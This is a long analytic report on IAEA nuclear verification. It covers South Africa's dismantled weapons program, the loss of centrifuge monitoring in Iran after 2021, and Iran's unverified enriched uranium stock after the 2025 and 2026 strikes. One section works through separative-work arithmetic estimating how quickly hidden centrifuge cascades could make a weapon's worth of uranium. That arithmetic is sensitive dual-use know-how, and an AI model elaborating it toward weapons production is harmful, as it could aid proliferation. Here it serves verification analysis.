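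Inspectors could not confirm part of the feed because the AEC would not identify the foreign suppliers of its previously unsafeguarded uranium or show the shipping documents. The type of feed mattered because a plant that starts with low-enriched uranium can make more HEU with the same effort. Inspectors analyzed samples and found no evidence that imported low-enriched uranium had been fed into the enrichment plants. The discrepancy at the second plant was also still open, but it had a lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

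Waste was another weak point because inspectors had to estimate the uranium in filters and scrap to close the balance. The AEC kept this waste in thousands of drums on a hill. Inspectors tried to choose drums at random, but the former inspectors told PNNL that there were cobras among the drums and that the last drum in the last row was hard to reach.

Critics like Cochran thought this left too much unresolved, and he wanted the IAEA or the United States to measure the tails properly. He inferred a discrepancy of around 100 kg from a remark made before the September 1993 findings, so his figure does not show that a discrepancy that large remained after them. He also estimated that South Africa held HEU equivalent to 735 kg at 90% enrichment, enough for about twelve of its simple weapons. That estimate is less exact than it looks, because his margin of 53 kg leaves out by far the largest uncertainty,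 the U-235 content of the tails. The IAEA did not publish the size of the discrepancy before or after the reduction, and South Africa kept its total HEU stock secret, on the grounds that it was all in one place. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the remaining uncertainty was more or less than a significant quantity, which is 25 kg of U-235.

### Checking weapons that no longer existed

The amount of HEU suggested a weapons program even before De Klerk disclosed it. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team, told PNNL that the stock was too large to be just fuel for Safari-1, and that the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself if De Klerk had not. After De Klerk's speech, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team and also assigned it to assess the weapons program.

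The team interviewed leading staff and visited the places where they had designed, built and stored the weapons. It compared the records of Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons, with the AEC's accounts, and concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had been returned and was under safeguards. Perricos and a colleague who could follow Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault cross-checking papers. Log books listed the numbered parts that had gone into each weapon, and the numbers on the surviving parts matched those in the books.

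Inspectors had fewer records to check because officials, on De Klerk's orders, destroyed the documents on the weapons program in the week before his speech. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program, because staff regarded it as ordinary metal, and nobody had documented the dismantling of the first device. Kelley (2023), who was an American weapons engineer on the IAEA team, concludes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors can analyze it thoroughly.

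South Africa also cooperated more fully after the announcement than before it. In 1992, acting on information it had received, the team asked to visit Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert. It saw a corrugated metal building, which its hosts described as a store and workshop, and the IAEA reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. No test had taken place, but South Africa had dug two shafts for one, and according to Stumpf, it built a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987. This was very probably the building the team had entered, but the hosts had not explained its purpose. In July 1993, South Africans filled both shafts with sand and concrete while inspectors watched.

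### Findings that answer different questions

It is easy to run the IAEA's conclusions together as one verdict, but they came over 18 years and concerned different things.

| Date | Finding or step | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | No evidence that the declared inventory or list of facilities was incomplete, but apparent discrepancies at both enrichment plants | Was there any sign of undeclared material or sites? | IAEA |
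| September 1993 | Declared HEU consistent with the pilot plant's feed and capacity; all HEU from the weapons returned | Did the plant's history support the declaration, and was the weapons program over? | IAEA |
| 1995 | Check of the initial report's correctness officially complete | Were the declared items as declared? | Kelley |
| 2004 | End of special monitoring of former weapons sites and equipment | Was anyone rebuilding the program? | Kelley |
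| 2010 | All nuclear material found to be in peaceful use or otherwise adequately accounted for | Was there undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country? | Kelley |

In its 1993 resolution, the IAEA General Conference only took note of the report and asked South Africa to remain transparent. Stumpf, however, describes the outcome as a positive verdict by the conference after 21 months of work.

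The 2010 conclusion had a different basis. The IAEA and South Africa had signed an additional protocol in September 2002, giving inspectors wider access. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA makes this kind of judgment every year, and in 2010 it first included South Africa among the states with such a protocol where it had found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. This was a judgment about the whole country in 2010, not a new calculation of how much HEU the pilot plant had made. Inspectors were still determining the contents of some HEU waste in 2012. Kelley regards this as an accounting problem and no reason to fear a revival of the weapons program.

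### How far cooperation replaced continuity

Hans Blix ran the IAEA during the South African investigation. In January 2003, while leading UN inspections in Iraq, he urged Baghdad to adopt "the South African model of co-operation", according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA 'an example to Iraq'* (2003). South Africa had given the IAEA a standing invitation to go anywhere at any time, "within reason". Kelley lists two agreed exceptions. Inspectors could not investigate the weapons program's foreign suppliers, because disclosure might have led to prosecutions of people and companies still in South Africa. They also could not ask about the military systems that would have delivered the weapons.

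South Africa's cooperation could give inspectors access only to evidence that already existed. Detailed logs let them reconstruct production month by month, but the weapons program had kept none for its depleted uranium, so equally willing officials could offer only their word. Most of the useful records dated from before South Africa had a declaration to defend. Plant staff had written them to run the process and satisfy financial auditors, which made them better evidence than a history written for inspectors would have been.

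It also helped that the pilot plant had closed. It had produced all of South Africa's HEU. The plant stopped in February 1990, and workers removed the stages that made HEU before inspectors came, so the quantity in dispute could not grow during the investigation and nobody had to separate old production from new.

South Africa wanted to be believed partly for strategic reasons. According to Stumpf, the weapons had become a liability as the threat on its borders eased, and joining the treaty promised acceptance abroad, especially in Africa. These incentives explain why South Africa tolerated a long and intrusive investigation, though Stumpf complains that outside pressure during it was unnecessary and might have derailed the process. They don't show that the declaration was true, since a government hiding 50 kg of HEU would also want to be believed. The stronger evidence was that inspectors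 could choose which periods to examine and test the age of the paper, and that the results were consistent. North Korea, by contrast, refused the sampling that could have tested its 2008 records.

Nobody could now repeat the whole South African investigation. On the IAEA's recommendation, the South Africans destroyed the remaining weapons records once inspectors had finished with them, because the records could have helped someone build a bomb. Perricos recalls trucks carrying the papers into the desert to be burned. His team's notes went into a safe in the director general's office, and he does not know what became of them. Kelley reports that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and that some turned up in 2008 and were shredded.

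## Iran from 2021: centrifuge production without monitoring

South Africa had closed its enrichment plant before inspectors began reconstructing what it had made. In Iran, inspectors could no longer monitor workshops that were still making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) in a thin-walled tube called a rotor. The heavier U-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving slightly more U-235 near the center. In some models, the rotor is several tubes joined by flexible rings called bellows. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators link about 170 of them into a cascade. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, and a newly made centrifuge contains none. The IAEA can count the machines in a declared enrichment plant, but Iran's safeguards agreement alone does not give the agency a routine right to monitor the workshops that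 make their parts.

### What the 2015 deal added

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) gave inspectors that view. Iran agreed to it in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, accepting limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (23 February 2021) describes the monitoring in place when Iran ended it.

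Iran declared how many rotor tubes and bellows it had made and held, and inspectors checked the items. Cameras and seals covered the equipment used to make these parts, as well as finished rotors and all centrifuges in storage. The IAEA knew, for example, that Iran took 97 centrifuges out of storage in one quarter to replace broken ones.

Inspectors also monitored heavy water, which lets some reactors run on natural uranium and can therefore help a state make plutonium. In the last quarter of monitoring, Iran made 7.0 tonnes, recovered 4.0 from contaminated stock, exported 5.4 and used 2.2. Its stock rose by 3.4 tonnes, which matches these figures. The IAEA verified how much uranium ore concentrate (the powder that uranium mills produce) Iran produced or acquired, and checked that all of it went to the conversion plant at Isfahan. This made it harder to divert raw material to a secret enrichment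 plant.

The centrifuge record already had weak points. By February 2021, Iran was making rotor tubes from carbon fiber that the IAEA had not kept under surveillance. In *Is Iran Mass Producing Advanced Gas Centrifuge Components?*, Heinonen and Albright (2017) had urged the United States and the IAEA to establish how many key parts Iran had made and how much equipment it had bought.

### Why Iran stopped

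The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. From May 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step, but it kept most of the monitoring until its parliament passed a law in December 2020. On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would end its "voluntary transparency measures" eight days later.

*Envoy* (2021), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, presents the law as an exercise of Iran's rights under the deal. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA offered to resume all the voluntary measures if the United States effectively lifted its sanctions, according to Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization. Mohammad Eslami, who became head of Iran's nuclear program later that year, said the cameras were not needed because the other parties had not kept their commitments (The Pioneer, *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*).

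The IAEA disputed one item on Iran's list, a rule requiring early notice of new nuclear facilities. It said the rule was a legal obligation that Iran could not suspend on its own. It made no such objection about the centrifuge workshops, and in a joint statement with Iran it described the JCPOA measures as voluntary. Iran therefore had a much better legal case for ending the workshop monitoring than for dropping the early notice, but the IAEA lost the same information whether or not Iran was entitled to stop.

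### Cameras without recordings

On 21 February 2021, the IAEA and Iran agreed on a stopgap. For up to three months, the IAEA's equipment would keep running and Iran would hold the recordings. If the deal was revived, Iran would hand them over and the IAEA could fill in the missing period.

In May, Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement to 24 June, but four days later Iran wrote that it had not extended the understanding and had only decided not to erase the data for up to a month. After 24 June, the IAEA had only informal indications that its cameras were still on. Equipment that does not transmit to Vienna needs servicing every three months, and by early September the IAEA reported that its confidence in the record had fallen significantly. Later that month, Iran let inspectors service the equipment and change the storage media everywhere except at Karaj, a workshop northwest of Tehran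 that made rotor tubes and bellows.

Karaj had suffered what Iran called a sabotage attack on 23 June. Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there and showed them to inspectors in September. One was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three of the cameras and sealed the media without examining their contents. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the memory, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021).

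Iran kept inspectors out for the rest of the autumn, saying it had to finish a security and legal investigation. *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* (Gambrell, 2021) reported that Iran also accused the attackers of using the IAEA's cameras to plan the sabotage. Iran gave no evidence, and the IAEA denied the claim. Meanwhile, Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* noted reports that the workshop was operating again. The IAEA installed new cameras in December, about six months after the attack, and could not be certain that nobody had made parts there during that time.

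The IAEA wrote in June 2022 that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge for rotors and bellows, but that it could still check Iran's future declarations against the surviving recordings and its other information.

Iran ended that possibility the same month. The IAEA's board censured Iran over its safeguards obligations, and Iran demanded the removal of the additional equipment. Between 9 and 11 June, inspectors removed 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and the flow monitor at the heavy-water plant. About 40 cameras used for ordinary safeguards were not affected, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The IAEA estimated that it might still be able to assess Iran's declarations if its equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks. A few cameras returned to centrifuge workshops in May 2023, but Iran withheld their recordings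 too.

### What a new baseline would take

In September 2022, twelve weeks after the removal, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) set out what the agency would need if Iran returned to the deal. Iran would have to supply all its records for the unmonitored period, and the IAEA would have to check them for consistency. Inspectors would need additional powers, including those in the additional protocol, and would have to establish whether the stored recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and accurate. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a Washington research group headed by David Albright, noted that this meant reviewing about a year and a half of video. Even if all of it proved accurate, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in reconciling Iran's declared centrifuges with the situation before February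 2021.

That November, in remarks quoted by Crisis Group, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi warned the board that a future baseline would take considerable time to establish and would be more uncertain the longer the situation lasted. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) goes further, stating that it "will not be possible to restore" knowledge of the production and inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

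Even full access would not let inspectors account for every centrifuge, as an invented example shows. Suppose Iran declares that it made 14,300 rotors during the gap, installed 13,000 and scrapped 1,300 as defective. Inspectors can count the installed machines, but if the scrap was sent to a smelter, they cannot tell whether Iran melted down 1,300 defective rotors or kept 1,300 good ones in a warehouse. Iran could also leave the 1,300 out of its declaration, and the count would still match. The number of centrifuges Iran could have made depends on how long the workshops ran and how much material they had, whereas the size of the Yongbyon core limited how much fuel North Korea could have unloaded in 1989. Centrifuges also don't need a purpose-built hall that inspectors already know about.

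### The limits that remain

The machines installed at declared plants provide a firm minimum for centrifuge production. Inspectors kept regular access to Natanz and Fordow until June 2025, so they could count cascades even though they could not monitor centrifuge production. Just before Israel and the United States bombed the plants that month, Iran had 125 full-sized cascades with over 20,000 machines. About 42 of these cascades used the IR-1, Iran's oldest type, and about 83 used more advanced models. Iran had about six advanced cascades in February 2021, two of them only partly filled, so it installed about 77 more in just under 52 months. At 164 to 174 machines each, that is roughly 13,000 centrifuges, or 250 a month.

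The number of machines Iran made during the gap could be lower or higher than this figure. Some of the machines were already in storage or existed as parts in February 2021, which would lower the number, while spares, breakages and machines that never reached a declared plant would raise it. If Iran made 10% more than it installed, the extra 1,300 machines would fill about eight cascades. At the same average pace, it would have gained another cascade's worth of unseen machines every six or seven months, which is one reason Grossi's warning about time was justified.

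Each rotor takes a certain amount of carbon fiber or high-strength metal, so inspectors could in principle calculate the maximum number of rotors from a complete record of Iran's imports and domestic production of these materials. But Iran was already using carbon fiber that was not under IAEA surveillance before the gap began, and in September 2022 the IAEA said it could not confirm how far this had continued. Inspectors would now have to rely on Iran's purchase records and any information from suppliers and foreign governments.

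Workshop capacity also gives a maximum for output, but only for workshops that inspectors know about, and Iran could easily move production. The IAEA reported that inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj on 22 January 2022 and were setting up cameras in a new workshop at Isfahan two days later. Iran then moved the Karaj machines to Natanz. Their output is known exactly only for the time they were sealed, when they made nothing. Iran told the IAEA that the machines would start work at Natanz on 13 April. Without the recordings, nobody outside Iran could determine how much they made.

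Satellite images can help find a workshop but show little about its output. After reports of the move, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso examined images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where new activity had begun in late 2020 or early 2021 (*Where are Iran’s new centrifuge manufacturing capabilities?*, 2022). Iran had also opened an interim assembly center in April 2021 and was digging a replacement under a mountain near Natanz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022).

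The 2025 attacks probably reduced what Iran could make afterward. Satellite images indicated that two buildings at Karaj were destroyed and that workshops in Tehran and Isfahan were hit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed Iran's ability to make centrifuges and had destroyed or disabled all of its nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. However, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* said that some centrifuges had likely survived.

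If the Institute is right, bombing removed the centrifuges that inspectors knew best. An extra 1,300 machines would have added about 6% to Iran's total before June 2025, but after the bombing they could be nearly all the working centrifuges it has. For the first time in over 15 years, the Institute published no estimate of how quickly Iran could make weapon-grade uranium, because any figure would have required speculation about centrifuges made but not deployed and about which uranium was available.

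### What a hidden plant could do

Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, from a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, calls production of weapon fuel at secret sites "sneakout". The speed depends on how many machines a plant has, how good they are and what uranium goes into them. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU):

work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

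P, T and F are the kilograms of product, leftovers (tails) and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. The table below applies the formula to one significant quantity, 25 kg of U-235, at 90% enrichment. It assumes that each centrifuge does 5 SWU a year, a round figure for an advanced machine, and that each cascade has 166 centrifuges.

| Feed (and assumed tails) | Feed needed | Work needed | One cascade | Eight cascades |
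|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.3%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 6.5 years | 10 months |
| 5% enriched (1%) | 620 kg | 1,070 SWU | 15 months | 2 months |
| 60% enriched (20%) | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4 weeks | under 4 days |

These times are optimistic for the operator because they leave out installing the machines, starting them up and turning the product into metal. Real cascades also lose some of their capacity. In the summer of 2022, two cascades of up to 164 machines each took 14 weeks to turn 5% uranium into 12.5 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which contains about 7.5 kg of U-235. At that rate they would have needed nearly 11 months to produce 25 kg of U-235. Two cascades could have produced that amount at 90% enrichment in under eight months, according to the formula.

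If a plant starts from natural uranium, the time it needs depends heavily on the size of the unknown centrifuge stock. One cascade would take years, but eight could finish within a year. The loss of ore monitoring also matters here, because a secret plant could use about six tonnes of uranium that inspectors had never counted. The ore concentrate would first have to be converted to UF6. Iran Watch notes that the 2025 strikes heavily damaged Iran's declared conversion plant, and that building a new one or using a secret one would increase the risk of detection.

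With 60% feed, the difference between one cascade and eight matters much less, because one is enough to produce weapon-grade material in about a month. Inspectors would therefore have to rule out even a single hidden cascade of 166 machines, just over 1% of the roughly 13,000 advanced centrifuges that Iran installed between 2021 and 2025. A reconstruction from workshop records would have to be accurate to about 1%, and uncertainty about scrap alone could make that impossible. Inspectors can also reduce the risk by accounting for the 60% uranium, but they have not been able to verify it since June 2025.

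In June 2026, five years after the IAEA stopped receiving the recordings, its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) said that the agency could not give any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory or on whether Iran was still making centrifuges. Some centrifuges could be at a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, and which inspectors have never seen. In September 2025, the Institute thought Iran was unlikely to have installed centrifuges there. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

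## Iran since June 2025: enriched uranium that inspectors have not been able to verify

Inspectors have a much better baseline for Iran's enriched uranium than for its centrifuges, because they measured the uranium regularly until June 2025. The amount of uranium in a container also does not grow over time. If most of the containers are intact, inspectors could recover much of the knowledge they have lost by finding and measuring them. They had not been able to start this work by November 2026, seventeen months after they last checked the stock.

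### The estimate for 13 June 2025

IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites, the last date for which there is an estimate. All but 834.4 kg of this was UF6, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The IAEA gives only an upper limit for the enrichment of each grade, so the last column below is a maximum.

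| Enrichment of the UF6 | Uranium | U-235, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |
| Total | 9,040.5 kg | about 650 kg |

The IAEA based these figures on what Iran had reported by 12 June, its own earlier inspections, and estimates from the plants' past operating records. It had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% uranium. The other 8 kg is presumably its estimate of what the centrifuges had produced since the last check. That 8 kg contains at most 4.8 kg of U-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the estimate was good for the day it describes.

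The 60% uranium is about 5% of the UF6 stock but contains around 40% of its U-235. This 265 kg of U-235 equals 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. Some U-235 would end up in the leftovers if Iran enriched the material to 90%. The stock would then be enough for nine significant quantities, assuming each takes 49 kg of feed, the figure used earlier for a hidden plant. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has spoken of as many as ten bombs.

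People still quote 440.9 kg because nobody has produced a later figure, and it is easy to mistake for a current one. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported in November that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of that size, but the IAEA says it cannot provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. Some early accounts of the strikes, such as one in The Week (2025), use 408.6 kg, which predates Iran's last weeks of production.

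### Seventeen months without a check

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, the fighting ended two days later, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons. Grossi told the agency's board in September that the suspension of inspections had been "inevitable" (IAEA, 2025). Iran had also added a legal barrier. Its parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the president approved the decision a week later (UN News, 2025).

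At the end of July the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month, so a check was already overdue. Inspectors returned in late August, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to restart inspections. The text is not public, but the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes its main terms: Iran would report on the bombed facilities and their nuclear material as soon as possible, the agency would keep giving advance notice of visits to undamaged facilities, and the two sides would review the approach to each site.

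The agency started with the easier task of inspecting undamaged facilities. It announced inspections in Tehran and Isfahan, but Iran at first allowed them at only one facility, a research reactor in Tehran. Inspectors made further visits in October and November. Iran never submitted the report on the bombed facilities. On 20 November the board adopted a resolution asking Iran for information on the uranium stock, including its locations and quantities. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

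By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that contained no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the bombed facilities. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped for a second time. Satellite images in March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab. Inspectors went back to Bushehr on 1–3 June.

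That month, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum with 14 points of agreement in principle on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The two sides disagreed almost immediately about what it meant for inspectors. Grossi said it gave them access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). The memorandum broke down before they resolved this. By Iran's account, the United States violated it after three weeks and resumed its attacks.

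On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Action there was unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the decision and both hold vetoes. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access. Iran answered in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the U.S. president was threatening further attacks. Grossi told the board on 19 November that inspectors had worked only at Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

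### How much survives

In June 2025 Grossi said that some of the 60% uranium could have been destroyed and some moved. Most later assessments suggest that the stock survived. Unnamed officials told CNN soon after the strikes that it had not been destroyed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. President Trump and other U.S. officials rejected the intelligence assessment reported alongside that remark, but their public argument was mainly about damage to facilities. The Arms Control Association later judged that the 60% stock had probably survived. These are informed opinions from people who had not seen the containers, and only a measurement can establish how much uranium remains.

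Satellite images can show a crater above a storage hall, but not the condition of the containers below. Inspectors would have to reach the containers, check their identifying marks and any surviving seals against the old records, and look for signs of tampering or leaks. An intact seal on an undamaged container would save them a lot of work.

For the rest, inspectors would need to measure both weight and enrichment. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the weight of UF6, so a container holding 30 kg of UF6 has about 20 kg of uranium. That includes 12 kg of U-235 at 60% enrichment but only 1 kg at 5%, and the scale reading is the same for both. Inspectors can determine enrichment by measuring the gamma rays that U-235 emits through the container wall, or more precisely by sending a sample to a laboratory. If the containers were intact, these measurements would let inspectors verify whatever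 uranium Iran showed them.

Uranium from broken containers is much harder to account for. UF6 reacts with moisture in the air to form a toxic, corrosive gas and a solid uranium compound, which may now coat walls, equipment and rubble. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25% even for a waste store, and the uncertainty for a bombed tunnel would probably be larger. If the attacks broke containers holding 100 kg of the 60% uranium, an uncertainty of 25% would make one standard deviation 25 kg of uranium, or 15 kg of U-235. Two standard deviations would be 30 kg of U-235, which is more than a significant quantity.

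Iran could then say that all the missing uranium was in the rubble, and inspectors could not check this precisely enough to rule out that a weapon's worth was elsewhere. In this example, two standard deviations stay below 25 kg of U-235 only if the attacks spilled less than about 83 kg. Whether inspectors could rule out a missing weapon's worth therefore depends heavily on how many containers broke, which the IAEA does not know.

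### Where it is

The best-known storage site is a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where four of Iran's declared facilities kept uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was there, according to Reuters. In July he told Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that the agency believed the enriched uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). His March statement does not account for all of the material, and even 10% of the 60% stock contains more than one significant quantity.

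Much of the recent evidence comes from commercial satellite images. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked Iran on 6 February to let inspectors check the inventory inside. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had been attacked and that normal safeguards were untenable. The vehicles could have been taking uranium out, bringing it in, clearing debris or doing something else. The agency also saw activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants but could not confirm its purpose.

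The 440.9 kg of uranium corresponds to about 650 kg of UF6. Iran could move it, containers included, in a few vehicles. Rock and steel easily block the weak radiation from enriched uranium, so distant sensors could not track the material. A long series of images showing no traffic would be some evidence that the material had not moved, but once vehicles come and go, images alone cannot rule out a transfer.

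Inspectors could account for the uranium if the containers in the tunnels matched the old inventory one by one. If the count fell short, they would know how much to look for but not where, and would have to search the country. Swabs could help them test a suspected hiding place, because traces remain for years after material is removed, but the traces would not show how much had been there. Inspectors took samples at three Iranian sites in 2019 and 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, the results pointed to nuclear material and contaminated equipment left from work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s.

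Another possible location is the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the tunnel network, but a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. In February 2026 Iran said that the plant too had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", but did not say whether it had contained nuclear material. The agency could not check even the claim of an attack, because it didn't know where the plant was.

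### Whether anyone has enriched more

Iranian officials have said the country no longer enriches uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. This is plausible, since the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. But the IAEA cannot verify the claim, and without a record of centrifuge production it cannot rule out a small enrichment plant elsewhere.

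New enrichment would use up feed, so inspectors could test for it indirectly by measuring how much uranium remains. Making one significant quantity of U-235 at 90% would use roughly a tenth of the 5% stock or a ninth of the 60% stock. Inspectors would notice either loss if they could account for both stocks to within a few percent, so they would need to count the 5% stock as carefully as the 60% stock. The test would fail if large amounts of either grade had spilled, or if Iran had used natural uranium from outside the monitored inventory.

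New production would also make a matching total weaker evidence that nothing had been removed. Suppose Iran took 50 kg of 60% enriched uranium from the tunnels and replaced it with 50 kg made at a secret plant. The total would still be 440.9 kg, so inspectors who checked only the total would miss the exchange. They might detect it by checking the seals, weights and enrichment levels of individual containers. Small differences in enrichment between containers would help them do this.

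Environmental samples are most informative at sites with no declared history of enrichment. Inspectors would learn little new from finding particles of 60% uranium at Natanz or Fordow. The same particles at the new Isfahan plant would require an explanation, but they wouldn't prove that enrichment had taken place there, because equipment from an older plant could have carried them in. Satellite images might show construction, power lines or ventilation at a suspected site, but would mainly help inspectors choose where to take samples.

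Who takes the samples also matters. An earlier arrangement let Iran collect its own samples at Parchin, a site linked to past weapons work. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, objected that procedures like this, together with the lack of interviews with key staff, undermined any definitive conclusion about Iran's program, according to Lawfare, a law and national security publication. Interviews with the people who moved the uranium could provide information that no instrument can, but after two wars Iran may be even less willing to let inspectors interview its scientists.

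### Obstruction and refusal

The damaged reactors at Fukushima, in Japan, are a useful comparison because the obstacle to verification there is almost purely physical. After the tsunami of March 2011, the fuel in three reactors melted and mixed with steel and concrete, and radiation keeps people away from it. Inspectors cannot count the melted fuel assemblies or weigh the uranium and plutonium in the debris as precisely as safeguards normally require. An exact account of the nuclear material may never be possible.

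But Japan kept its safeguards agreement and additional protocol in force and continued to cooperate with the IAEA. The radiation that keeps inspectors out also makes it extremely difficult to remove fuel secretly, and inspectors can monitor the few routes out. Inspectors are unsure how much nuclear material is in each part of the debris, but they have little reason to suspect that anyone has taken any.

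Iran has physical obstacles as well. Rubble may block some tunnels, and spilled UF6 would be dangerous to approach. But UF6 in an intact container is easy to move, unlike melted reactor fuel. The traffic at Isfahan in early 2026 shows that people could reach at least the tunnel entrance while inspectors could not.

Several of the agency's requests did not involve entering a damaged building. It asked for a written report on the condition of the bombed sites and their uranium. It also asked for design information for the new Isfahan plant, and offered to examine that information at the headquarters of Iran's nuclear energy organization in Tehran. Iran had provided neither by the time of the agency's June 2026 report, and damage to the buildings cannot explain why.

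Fear of another attack might explain Iran's silence. A truthful report would list where the remaining uranium is, and Iran would have to trust that the list did not reach the countries that had bombed it. In November 2026 Iran complained to the IAEA about a U.S. offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. A government with nothing to hide from inspectors could still have a strong reason to hide a storage site from foreign air forces, but a government diverting uranium could make the same complaint, so the complaint does not show that Iran has diverted none.

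### Can a threatened state suspend inspections?

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, made the country's fullest public case on the day of the September 2026 vote. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", citing Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover impossibility of performance and fundamental changes of circumstances. He pointed out that the agency had been first to stop inspections, for safety reasons, and blamed the loss of continuity of knowledge on the war. In his account, Iran was unable to carry out its obligations but had not suspended them.

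The IAEA accepts part of this. Grossi has repeatedly said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and the agency acknowledges that the strikes created an unprecedented situation. But it holds that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In a letter of 3 February 2026, Grossi told Iran that it could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The four Western governments behind the September resolution went further, saying in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), citing the agency, that no current technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed facilities.

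The Vienna Convention's conditions would be hard for Iran to meet. Article 61 applies when something indispensable for carrying out a treaty has disappeared or been destroyed. If this makes it impossible to carry out the treaty only temporarily, a state may suspend the treaty only for that period. Article 61 could plausibly excuse a refusal to take inspectors into a collapsed tunnel, or into any site during an air raid, but it is much less convincing as a reason to withhold a written report. Article 62 requires a change that radically transforms the obligations still to be performed, and Iran would have to explain why danger at some sites had radically transformed its obligations under the agreement as a whole.

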